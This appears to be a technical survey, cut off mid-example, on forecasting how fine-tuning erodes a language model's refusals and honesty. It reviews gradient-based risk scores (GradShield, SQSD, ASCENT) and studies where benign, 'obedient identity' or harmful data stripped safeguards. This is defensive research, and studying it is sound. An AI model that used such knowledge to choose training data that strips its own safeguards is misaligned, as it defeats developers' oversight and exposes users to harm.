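# Forecasting how a fine-tuning step will change a language model's safety behavior

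## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to improve its answers to legal questions or to teach it a company's writing style. Before release, developers usually put a model through safety alignment, which trains it to refuse harmful requests and to admit what it does not know. Fine-tuning can undo part of this training, even when the new data are harmless. Developers would therefore like to know, before they fine-tune an aligned model, whether the new data will make it less honest or worse at refusing harmful requests.

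The worry dates from 2023, when Xiangyu Qi and co-authors showed that further training on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, weakened the guardrails of aligned models. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and a 2024 follow-up, in which Luxi He and co-authors selected 100 benign examples whose effect on the weights resembled that of harmful ones. Training on those examples raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random examples.

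Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, that careful selection is not needed. They fine-tuned every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 100 Alpaca examples, and its ASR rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. The same training raised the ASR of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with LoRA, a lighter method described below, the two models had ASRs of 2.4 and 4.5 percent, slightly safer than before training.

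Fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe, and published results disagree even about the same data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to refusals after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) also used LoRA and GSM8K, and reports that harmful answers rose from 5.1 to 6.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent for Qwen-3-4B. Results also vary between instruction datasets. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 16 percent after training on Dolly and zero after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA. Gentler training settings alone lowered the Dolly figure to about 5 percent.

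Honesty can decline in the same way. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on factual questions, and it became markedly worse at indicating that a question had no answer. About 60 updates on honesty data restored much of this behavior. One cause of the decline is training on answers that contain facts the model never learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) reduced invented facts by keeping only the claims in training answers that the base model could recall consistently.

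### What an update does to the weights

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which form a long vector w. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on a training example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the example's answer, so a likely answer has a low loss. The gradient of the loss, g, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

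How far it steps depends on the learning rate η, a small number such as 0.00002. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, the update d is the gradient of the current batch, reversed and scaled:

d = −η g

Most language models train with Adam instead, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
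d = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly earlier values fade from the averages, and ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes step sizes more even across weights. On the first step, with the usual start-up correction, almost every weight moves by about η, however small its gradient. An Adam update can therefore point in quite a different direction from the gradient, and it also depends on earlier batches.

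A forecast has to use the update that the optimizer will actually make. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much individual training examples contributed to models trained with Adam. When the estimates assumed SGD instead, they agreed poorly with the true contributions. The paper gives the correlation as about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation exceeded 0.99 for estimates based on Adam's update rule.

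LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W the model uses

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a fixed scale. With r = 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. One step changes the product BA by B ΔA + ΔB A, plus a term ΔB ΔA that is small enough to ignore when η is small. In the usual set-up B starts at zero, so the first step moves only B. The same batch thus produces a different d under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, and a forecast made for one does not automatically carry over to the other.

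### The expansion behind most forecasts

Let S(w) be a safety score, any number that measures a safety property of the model with weights w, with higher meaning safer. If S is smooth, calculus gives its value after an update d:

S(w + d) = S(w) + ∇S(w)·d + ½ dᵀH d + remainder

S(w) is the current score. The vector ∇S(w) is the safety gradient, the direction in weight space in which the score rises fastest. Its dot product with the update d is the first-order forecast of the change in score, which is positive if d points partly along the gradient, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are at right angles. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Adding its term gives the second-order forecast. The remainder is the part of the change that this forecast leaves out.

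Doubling the update doubles the first-order term, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the leading part of the remainder by eight. The effect of a small update is therefore nearly linear, but the approximation uses quantities measured at w, so it loses accuracy as the weights move away from w. It can be accurate for ordinary prediction loss. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) compared both forecasts with the real change in loss on held-out text after single SGD updates of GPT-2, a small older model. The first-order forecast was generally within 10 percent of the real change, and the second-order forecast within 4 percent. These figures are for loss on ordinary text, and the forecasts may not be as accurate for refusals.

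The first-order term can also vanish. Shi and colleagues write out this expansion for a loss that measures dishonesty, then drop the gradient because they assume the starting model has settled at a local optimum, where the slope is about zero. Under this assumption, every first-order forecast of honesty would be "no change". The assumption is strong because developers train a model on a mixture of goals, and the loss for any one goal can still slope steeply at a point that is optimal for the mixture.

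### Choosing a score that has a slope

People care about ASR, but it has no useful gradient, so forecasters differentiate a substitute for it. ASR is the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the model's answer unsafe. If the model always picks its most likely token, a tiny change in the weights usually changes no tokens, and ASR stays the same until a token changes and makes it jump. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. If answers are sampled randomly, the expected ASR is smooth, but estimating its gradient takes many answers per request.

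The most common stand-in is the refusal margin. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for filtering fine-tuning data, computes it as the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" at the first position of the answer. Guo and colleagues take the highest logit among a set of refusing opening tokens and subtract the highest among a set of complying ones. The first token can indicate whether the whole answer will be a refusal because refusals depend on their openings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1 percent of its answers to a benchmark of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The unaligned base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time, but only 2.1 percent when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

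The margin is an imperfect measure of whether an answer is safe. The token "I" can begin "I can help" as well as a refusal. However, Hu and colleagues found that the logit of "Sure" rose even when they trained on the "I can help" wording. A model can also begin with a complying token and still give a safe answer.

A broader measure is the log-probability of a complete written refusal, which covers every token, but it favors one particular wording.

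Another score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Qi and colleagues compute it token by token between the fine-tuned model and the original aligned model on harmful requests. At the aligned weights the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and only the curvature term can be used to forecast a change. The divergence also increases whether the model becomes more cautious or less.

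One can also examine the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Subtracting the average activation on refusing answers from the average on complying answers gives a trait direction, and an activation's score is how far it lies along that direction. Reddy and colleagues describe one such method, DataShield, which ranks training documents by how far they shift along a compliance direction.

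A forecast that uses any of these stand-ins can fail in two ways. The expansion may predict the change in the stand-in wrongly, or the stand-in may change without a corresponding change in ASR. For example, a one-logit drop in the average refusal margin changes hardly any answers if most requests had a margin of five logits, but eliminates most refusals if most requests had a margin of half a logit.

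Measurements of the change in safety are also unreliable. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, one benchmark showed it was safer than the original and another showed it was less safe. After training on multiple-choice questions, their Qwen-3-4B began answering harmful requests with single letters, and the automatic judge, Llama Guard, marked many of these answers as unsafe. The recorded rate of harm for one such model rose from 27.0 percent before training to 48.7 percent after, partly because its answers were incoherent. A forecast of the change in safety therefore needs to specify the requests, the judge and the point in training.

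### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest useful claim is that one example is riskier than another. Reddy and colleagues say explicitly that they need only this kind of ranking. They use their scores to decide which examples to remove, so the scores don't have to predict the size of any effect.

The standard test is to retrain on filtered data. Reddy and colleagues removed the riskiest fifth of Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples, and trained small models on the rest. For comparison, they also trained models on the full set, on the set with a random fifth removed, and on the set without the fifth that a language model judged least safe. The random removal controls for the possibility that training on less data itself does less damage. Under an attack that appends an optimized string to each harmful request, the attack success rate against a Qwen model was 47.7 percent after training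 on the full set, 47.3 percent after the language model's filtering, and 37 percent after Reddy and colleagues' filtering.

Removing the top fifth tests only one end of the ranking. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the whole ranking by training a separate model on each of five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered from riskiest to safest. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, with one version of their score, the ASRs were 71, 29, 10, 7 and 3 percent. ASR fell from each group to the next, as predicted, in 10 of 12 such series; a random ordering would match the prediction about once in 120 tries. When a researcher can measure the effects of many examples or batches, a rank correlation between the predicted and measured orders gives a finer test.

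They also ran a simple baseline that ignores the weights, a reward model that grades how safe each training text reads. It got the full order right in only one of six series. But the groups it rated riskiest and safest differed in ASR by 43.8 points on average, nearly as much as the 49.9 points for the weight-based score.

Such a baseline does better when the data are openly harmful. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 98 percent. Filtering the data with Llama Guard cut it to 7 percent, and filtering with GradShield cut it to 1 percent. They also tested 100 examples that contain nothing overtly harmful but train the model to adopt an obedient identity. The ASR was then 75 percent without a filter, 53 percent with Llama Guard and 1 percent with GradShield. A test that uses only overtly harmful data will therefore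 understate the advantage of a weight-based method like GradShield.

A method can rank training examples correctly by risk without showing whether fine-tuning on them will make a model more or less safe. Guo and colleagues trained a safety-aligned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that He's method ranked as least risky, and the attack success rate rose from 0 to 54 percent. Training on 100 random examples raised it to 83 percent, so the ranking was informative, but a developer who took "least risky" to mean "safe" would have released an unsafe model.

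We can test a forecast of the sign by counting how often it is right across many updates. It should do better than always answering "worse". That baseline would be hard to beat on Alpaca and Dolly, so the test also needs datasets that leave safety unchanged or improve it, such as ORCA in the experiments of Kim and colleagues.

Forecasts of the size of a change should be calibrated, meaning that changes forecast at −0.2 should average −0.2 when measured. Correlation cannot show this, because forecasts that are always a tenth of the true change still have a perfect correlation and a perfect ranking. For whole runs, chance also limits accuracy. In the obedient-identity experiment, the ASR of 75 percent was a mean over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of nearly 12 points. A forecast that ignores the seed cannot be expected to come closer than that to the result of a single run. For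 a single step, the ASR is too coarse a measure. With 330 test requests and an ASR of 5 percent, sampling error alone is about 1.2 points, which is more than one gentle update is likely to shift the ASR, so the comparison has to use a smooth score.

The strongest forecast is that the attack success rate (ASR) will, or will not, cross a limit such as 10 percent. It requires predicting the size of the change correctly and knowing how far the model is from the limit. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B through training on 5,000 Dolly examples, measuring how far its weights drifted towards those of a deliberately harmful model. During the first and larger part of the drift, a safety score from a reward model fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed and the score fell below 1. Extrapolating from the early scores would have predicted only a mild decline.

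A forecast of whether a model will cross a safety threshold should be judged by its missed crossings and false alarms, but few methods make forecasts that can be checked this way. GradShield measures safety after training instead. It first fine-tunes on all the data and tests the model. If the model fails, it scores the examples, removes the riskiest and trains again. When half the data were harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) was 26 percent after one round of filtering and 1 percent after a second.

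### One step, a whole run, and hindsight

The expansion describes one update, but a fine-tuning run consists of tens to thousands, and each changes the gradient that the next one uses. A few steps can be enough to change safety behavior. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent at the start to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

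The Data Shapley method of Wang and colleagues adds up accurate one-step estimates along a training run, but each estimate uses the weights at that step, which requires running the training up to that point. A forecast can use only the starting weights. Hu and colleagues define an example's risk as the safety of a model trained without it minus the safety of a model trained with it. They prove that a dot product of gradients, averaged over the weights met during training, approximates this risk with an error of order nη² for n steps at learning rate η. One example's effect is of order η, so the relative error is of order nη, roughly the distance the weights travel. In practice, they compute the dot product only once, at the starting weights.

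A forecast also differs from an explanation in timing. It may use only the current model, the new data and a test set chosen in advance, while attribution after the fact may also use the trained model. *Follow the Gradient* contains both. Its filtering of Tulu 3 relied on a forecast, since it was done before training and used a fixed set of unsafe answers. Its other experiment concerns emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, here insecure computer code. Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers from models that had already become misaligned, then tested whether the gradients of the insecure code were more similar to those of the harmful answers than the gradients of matched secure code were. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5 percent of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4 percent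 for a Qwen model, where chance is 50. This result is evidence about causes rather than a forecast, because the test required harmful answers that did not exist before training.

The risk scores of Wang and colleagues fall in between. They rank examples before the runs that test the ranking, but the method computes part of each score at a checkpoint from an earlier fine-tuning run. It uses that checkpoint because safety was especially sensitive there.

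### The trial update

A developer can measure the effect of a single step directly by copying the model, applying the update to the copy, testing it and then discarding it. This trial update includes the curvature and every higher term, uses the developer's own optimizer, and works with ASR as well as with smooth scores. An approximation is worth using only if it has some advantage over the trial update. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away changes smaller than about 0.2 percent of a weight, so the copy needs higher precision.

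For one batch, the trial also takes little compute. The trial and the first-order forecast both need the training gradient. The trial then runs the test requests forward through the changed model, while the forecast runs them forward and backward through the current one. The backward pass normally takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so with a smooth score the trial can take less compute than the forecast, even though its answer is exact and the forecast is approximate. For a whole run, the equivalent of a trial is to do the run and then test the model's safety, which is how GradShield begins.

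Forecasting becomes more practical than testing when there are many candidates. Testing each of Tulu 3's 939,343 examples with its own trial update and 100 test requests would take about 94 million forward passes, in addition to the training gradients. A first-order forecast computes the safety gradient once, from the same 100 requests, and then needs one dot product per example. Reddy and colleagues computed compressed gradients for the whole set in about an hour on eight H100 processors, using a small model and only its last four blocks of layers.

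## The first-order forecast: comparing the update with the safety gradient

The first-order forecast keeps only the linear term of the expansion, ∇S(w)·d. The forecaster chooses some harmful requests and a smooth score, such as the refusal margin, and averages the score over the requests. One backward pass gives the safety gradient, s = ∇S(w). A second, on the training batch, gives the training gradient g. The optimizer's rule turns g into the update d, and the forecast adds up one product for every trainable weight:

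ΔS ≈ s·d = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

For SGD, the predicted change in safety is −η s·g, where η is the learning rate, s is the safety gradient and g is the gradient of the training loss. Each step moves the parameters against g, so safety should fall when s and g point in the same direction and rise when they point in opposite directions.

The choice of optimizer can reverse the sign of the forecast. Suppose a model has two weights, a safety gradient of (3, −1), a training gradient of (1, 4) and a learning rate of 0.1. SGD moves the weights by (−0.1, −0.4). The first move lowers safety by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.4, so the forecast is a gain of 0.1. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, against the sign of its training gradient, which gives (−0.1, −0.1). The first move still lowers safety by 0.3, but the second now raises it by only 0.1, so the forecast is a loss of 0.2.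 In a model with billions of weights, the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel whenever the safety gradient and the update are close to perpendicular, and the sign of the total then depends on how the optimizer scales each weight's move.

With SGD, the forecast for a batch is the average of the forecasts for its examples. If the gradient (1, 4) is the average of (2, 0) from one example and (0, 8) from another, the examples' forecasts are −0.6 and +0.8, and the batch's forecast is their average, +0.1. Researchers can therefore score examples one at a time and remove the worst. Adam rescales the combined gradient and mixes in gradients from earlier batches, so the scores of single examples no longer average exactly to the batch's forecast, even for one step.

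### Gradient matching

Luxi He and co-authors introduced this way of finding risky examples in harmless-looking data in 2024. As Reddy and colleagues describe the method, it starts from harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, and the same instructions paired with refusals. It averages the loss gradient over each set, using only the first ten tokens of each answer, to get g_harm and g_safe. The risk score of a training example z with gradient g(z) is then

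g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

He's risk score gives the first-order forecast for a safety score defined as the loss on the harmful answers minus the loss on the refusals. This safety score rises as harmful answers become less likely and refusals more likely. Its gradient is g_harm − g_safe, so an SGD step on z changes it, to first order, by −η times the risk score. The benign examples that ranked highest were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions.

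Later tests of the ranking gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues applied the five-group test described in the previous section to He's gradient score. For Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly, the ASRs fell in the predicted order, from 57 percent in the group ranked riskiest to 17 percent in the group ranked safest. For Qwen3-8B, the extremes were reversed, with 3 percent in the group ranked riskiest and 16 percent in the group ranked safest. The score predicted the full order correctly in one of six series. A low score also doesn't guarantee safety, since Guo and colleagues broke a model's refusals with the examples the score ranked lowest.

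### GradShield

GradShield, the filtering method of Hu and colleagues, is designed to estimate the leave-one-out risk defined in the previous section. This risk is how much safer a model would be, on average over many training runs, without a given example z. Measuring it directly would require new training runs for every example, so GradShield approximates it with a dot product.

Their proof compares a run that includes z, at a random position in the order, with a run that skips it. A finished model's safety is its starting safety plus the changes made at each step. The starting safety and all the steps before z are the same in both runs, so they cancel. What remains is the direct effect of the step on z, plus an indirect effect: every later step starts from slightly shifted weights and therefore changes safety by a slightly different amount. The shift is of order η and so is each step,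 which makes each of these differences of order η². There can be up to n of them. If u(z) is the gradient of z after the optimizer has rescaled it, the result is

risk(z) = η × average of u(z)·s + O(nη²)

where the average runs over the weights that the model passes through in training.

The error term is the influence of z on how later examples change the model. Its relative size is of order nη, so it doubles when the number of steps n doubles, and stays the same if the learning rate η is also halved. GradShield's main experiments used 1,100 examples, batches of eight, three passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.0001, which gives about 410 steps and an nη of 0.04. Under Adam, this is roughly the most a single weight can move. It is large compared with the starting entries of A, which lie between −0.016 and 0.016 in a usual LoRA set-up for a layer with 4,096 inputs. In the obedient-identity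 experiments, nη was about 0.2. The theorem therefore does not guarantee accurate scores for runs like these, and the evidence that the scores are accurate comes from the experiments.

The proof also assumes the update is a smooth function of the current gradient. Adam satisfies this only loosely, because its steps are close to the sign of the gradient and can flip when a gradient crosses zero, and because its averages include gradients from earlier batches.

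GradShield computes u(z)·s once, at the starting weights, using a single harmful request and the difference between the logits of "I" and "Sure". Hu and colleagues chose these tokens after tracking the most likely first token of each answer while they trained three models on harmful data. At the start of training, both Llama models opened every answer with "I", and Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 85 percent of its answers. "Sure" replaced "I" within 10 to 15 steps for Llama-3.1 and Qwen, and within 20 to 25 for Llama-2.

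A harmful run removes a model's refusals within the first few steps, and the theorem's average includes all the later steps, so the starting weights are a better place to compute the score. The leave-one-out target is also uninformative once refusals are gone. If 100 harmful examples push the ASR to 98 percent, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each appears harmless. The dot product at the starting weights measures what an example does to a model that still refuses. When Hu and colleagues computed the scores on models already fine-tuned on harmful data, the filter stopped working.

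GradShield fine-tunes on all the data and tests the resulting model before filtering anything, so it measures whether the dataset is harmful. It uses its gradient scores only to identify which examples are responsible. However, a developer could compute the same scores before any training.

To set a cutoff, the method fits the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, the cutoff is the highest score in the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it is two standard deviations above the mean. The method then removes the examples above the cutoff, retrains on the rest, and tests the model again. It lowers the cutoff if the model is still unsafe and raises it if the model has lost too much skill at its task. Because the cutoff depends on the other examples in the dataset, even a set of purely harmless examples would have some above its cutoff, so a score above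 the cutoff doesn't mean that an example will damage the model.

Hu and colleagues compared one round of filtering with several other defenses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 examples of one of three kinds. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Defense | Openly harmful answers | Red-team dialogues | Obedient identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
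| Llama Guard filter | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Added safety examples | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| BackdoorAlign | 84 | 2 | 11 |
| Safe LoRA | 99 | 18 | 62 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that carry a hidden trigger phrase, and Safe LoRA projects the finished update onto directions associated with alignment. GradShield was the only defense that kept the ASR below 10 percent on all three kinds of data, but mixing in safety examples worked better on the red-team dialogues. With the openly harmful examples, GradShield also kept the ASR to 5 percent or less on four other tasks. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training.

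Filtering was less effective when most of the data were harmful. With 90 percent harmful data, the attack success rate was still 95 percent after one round of filtering and 25 percent after two, well above the 6 percent maximum stated in the paper's abstract. Most of these tests also measure whether the score can separate 100 examples that damage safety badly from 1,000 that barely affect it. Ranking ordinary instruction data by risk is harder because the differences are smaller.

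### Can one probe request be enough?

A safety gradient computed from one harmful request might reflect that request's wording more than the model's general tendency to refuse. To check, Hu and colleagues scored 500 training examples, 100 from each of five datasets, with each of ten requests. The scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average score from the other nine. Three of the five datasets were harmful, so some of this agreement comes from the wide gap between harmful and ordinary data. The correlation could be lower among ordinary examples alone.

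In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report a result that might explain the agreement. They first damaged models by training them on 100 harmful examples, then trained them on a single refusal to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" The refusal training reduced the attack success rate from 95.5 percent to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 98.8 to 10 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, which had a rate of 12.1 percent before the harmful training.

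They trace this to the structure of the safety gradient, which in their case is the gradient of the loss on the refusal. For each weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix of the same size, and singular value decomposition splits it into rank-one pieces ordered by strength. In four models, the 20 strongest of thousands of possible pieces held 86 to 95 percent of the gradient's squared norm. Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions in the gradient of one general refusal with those in the average gradient of a set of refusals. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap.

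Low rank does not by itself explain why one probe can suffice. Backpropagation computes a weight matrix's gradient by summing one rank-one term per token, so any short text has a low-rank gradient, whatever its subject. Two low-rank gradients can also point in unrelated directions. The overlap is more relevant, but it compares sets of directions and ignores their signs. A gradient and its negative overlap completely but give opposite forecasts. Zhang and colleagues write that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the harmful gradients. That would be stronger support, but they give no measurement.

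A simpler explanation is that, for every request, the refusal margin is the same linear function of the model's final activation, with coefficients equal to the output weights for "I" minus those for "Sure". Each backward pass therefore starts from the same vector, and the gradients differ only to the extent that the requests produce different activations in the model. The correlation of 0.92 is direct evidence that the resulting scores agree, while the low-rank finding is at most compatible with that agreement.

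### SQSD

Wang and colleagues' risk score, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), replaces the safety gradient with the difference in weights between two trained models. To get a danger direction, they fine-tuned an aligned model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They got a safety direction by training the same model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. As a check, they moved the weights of three models straight along the danger directions, and the models' safety scores fell steadily.

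To score a training example, they compute one gradient-descent step on the LoRA matrices A and B. The resulting change in the full weight matrix is

ΔW ≈ −η (B ∇_A + ∇_B A)

where ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients for A and B. The formula again omits the small product of the two changes. For each weight matrix, they take the cosine between ΔW and the danger direction and subtract the cosine between ΔW and the safety direction. The sum over all matrices is the risk score.

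The argument that links this score to behavior makes a much larger approximation. Wang and colleagues expand the loss on a training example z around the original weights w, as far as the weights w_harm of the harmful model:

η [L(z, w) − L(z, w_harm)] ≈ (update from z)·(w_harm − w)

A large projection on the danger direction suggests that the harmful model assigns the example a higher probability than the original model does. This inference relies on a first-order expansion, which omits terms that grow with the square of the distance between the two models, and a whole fine-tuning run of about 3,750 steps separates them. The score also assumes plain gradient descent, while the test runs used a version of Adam. The support for SQSD therefore comes from its experiments rather than from this derivation.

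Dividing by the length of ΔW, as the cosine does, was essential. In Dolly, the 1,000 examples with the shortest answers, four to nine tokens long, had losses of 2 to 12, while most longer answers had losses of 1 to 4. The first token of an answer is hard to predict because many openings are possible, and the end-of-text marker is unexpected after only a few words. These two tokens raise the average loss more in a short answer than in a long one. High loss produces a large gradient and therefore a large raw dot product.

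Without normalization, the examples ranked riskiest had answers of 12 tokens on average, and the ASRs of the five groups did not follow the ranking (13, 32, 41, 17 and 1 percent). But when Wang and colleagues grouped examples by length alone, the group with the shortest answers had the lowest ASR, 1.8 percent. With normalization, however, an example that barely moves the weights gets the same score as one that moves them far in the same direction, so SQSD cannot forecast the size of a change.

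The rankings carried over to other models. Scores from Llama-3.1-8B ordered Alpaca examples correctly for Qwen3-8B, with ASRs from 43 percent in the riskiest group down to 2 percent in the safest. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ordered Dolly examples correctly for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, with ASRs from 29 down to 2 percent. Scores computed for LoRA worked for full fine-tuning too, with ASRs from 11 down to 3 percent. Reddy and colleagues found similar transfer with a simpler gradient score. They filtered Tulu 3 with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, and under the same optimized-string attack the ASR fell from 38 to 30 percent for a small Llama model and from 48 to 41 percent for a small Olmo model.

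Only the ranking transfers between models. When Wang and colleagues used Qwen's scores to sort Dolly for Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the group ranked safest still produced an attack success rate of 28 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for the equivalent group on Qwen.

The main result, a correct order in 10 of 12 series, also somewhat overstates how well SQSD would forecast in practice. SQSD relies on an earlier checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues normally used the one where safety was most sensitive to drift. In at least three of the series they used a different one. They explain that they sometimes did so because the most sensitive checkpoint gave scores that failed to predict the damage consistently. A forecaster who has not yet run the training cannot choose a checkpoint that way. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with two other sets of harmful requests, the order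 was correct in 9 of 12 series each time.

### Drift first, collapse later

Wang and colleagues developed SQSD after tracking how models' weights changed during fine-tuning on harmless data. They saved the model every 150 steps and measured how far the weights had moved along the danger and safety directions. In all six combinations of three models and two datasets, the weights moved steadily along the danger directions but hardly at all along the safety direction.

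Safety did not fall in proportion to this drift. In five of the six combinations, it declined slowly and then collapsed, as already described for Qwen3-8B on Dolly. Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca lost safety at a more even rate.

A forecast made at the starting weights reflects only the gentle slope there. It can have the right sign and rank examples correctly while greatly underestimating the damage. Wang and colleagues suggest that an aligned model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where moderate changes do little harm, and quickly becomes unsafe once it leaves. The measurements are consistent with this but do not establish it, because a projection measures movement along only one direction, and movement in other directions may have contributed to the collapse.

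### How quickly a safety gradient goes out of date

One remedy is to recompute the safety gradient as training proceeds. *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this is necessary. Its safety score covers whole answers instead of first tokens. The model answers harmful requests, a version of Llama Guard rates the answers, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the rating with respect to the model's weights.

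Researchers tracked the strongest components of the safety gradient during fine-tuning and measured the cosine between the old components and newly computed ones. After 16 steps, the cosine was still above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks, and it kept falling. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. At that angle, the old gradient is still a fair guide for an update that points clearly along or against it, but the forecast can have the wrong sign for an update within 37 degrees of perpendicular to it.

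ASCENT also uses the forecast to change the training, which tests whether the forecast identifies the harmful part of an update. It splits each update along the strongest pieces of the safety gradient, shrinks the parts forecast to be harmful and leaves the rest unchanged. Qi and colleagues added ASCENT's components one at a time, on two models and four tasks. A corrective step up the safety gradient lowered the ASR by an average of 13.4 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but made the models worse at their tasks. Also shrinking the harmful parts increased the reduction to 20.2 points and restored their task performance. Recomputing the gradient every 16 steps increased the reduction to 24.4 points.

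Increasing the interval between computations from 16 steps to 24 raised the attack success rate by 3.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the task. Forecasts from the starting weights therefore lose accuracy within a few dozen steps, which is a small part of most fine-tuning runs.

### The same behavior can come with different forecasts

A forecaster needs the weights themselves, because two models that behave identically can respond differently to the same update. Consider a model with one input x, two weights and the output f = w₂w₁x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same product, so the two models give the same output for every input. Let ℓ′ be the slope of the training loss with respect to the output. The gradient is ℓ′xw₂ for the first weight and ℓ′xw₁ for the second, and one SGD step changes the product by

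Δ(w₂w₁) ≈ −η ℓ′x (w₁² + w₂²)

The factor in brackets is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second, so the same example at the same learning rate changes the second model's behavior 50 times as much. If the output were a refusal margin, both models would have the same margin on every test before the update, but the correct forecasts would differ by a factor of 50. With a sign-like Adam step, the change is proportional to w₁ + w₂, which is 2 for the first model and 10.1 for the second, so the gap is smaller but still there.

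In this example only the size of the change differs, but when the weights are matrices, the direction can differ too. In LoRA, for instance, multiplying A by an invertible matrix and B by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged, so the model gives the same answers. The direction in which the next update changes BA can still differ between the two versions of the model, so the update may raise safety in one and lower it in the other. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no test based only on a model's inputs and outputs can certify how it will behave after an update.

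## How training on one example changes answers to unrelated prompts

The first-order forecast gives the expected change in safety as one number, which does not explain why training on an arithmetic example would change the model's answer to a question about burglary. The tangent kernel regroups the factors of the same forecast to separate how wrong the model was on the training example from how strongly the weights connect that example to the test prompt.

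Take a model with a single output f. Call the training example u and the test prompt o. By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss is e(u)∇f(u), where the error e(u) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. An SGD step moves the weights by −η e(u)∇f(u), so to first order the output on the test prompt changes by

Δf(o) ≈ −η K(o,u) e(u), where K(o,u) = ∇f(o)·∇f(u)

The tangent kernel K is positive if the weight changes that raise one output also raise the other, negative if they lower it, and zero if they don't change it. K depends on the weights as well as the texts, so it can be large for two texts on unrelated subjects.

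Suppose f is the refusal margin with its sign reversed, so the model complies when f is positive. Let f be a weighted sum of three features of a prompt: whether it is phrased as a request, whether it contains numbers and whether it mentions a crime. The weights are 1, 0 and −1.1. The training example is a maths problem with features (1, 1, 0) and a complying answer. Its f is 1, so the probability of compliance is 0.73 and the error is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. The harmless test prompt, which asks how to split a restaurant bill, has the same features. The harmful test prompt, which asks how to break into a house, has features (1, 0, 1). Its f is −0.10, so the model narrowly refuses.

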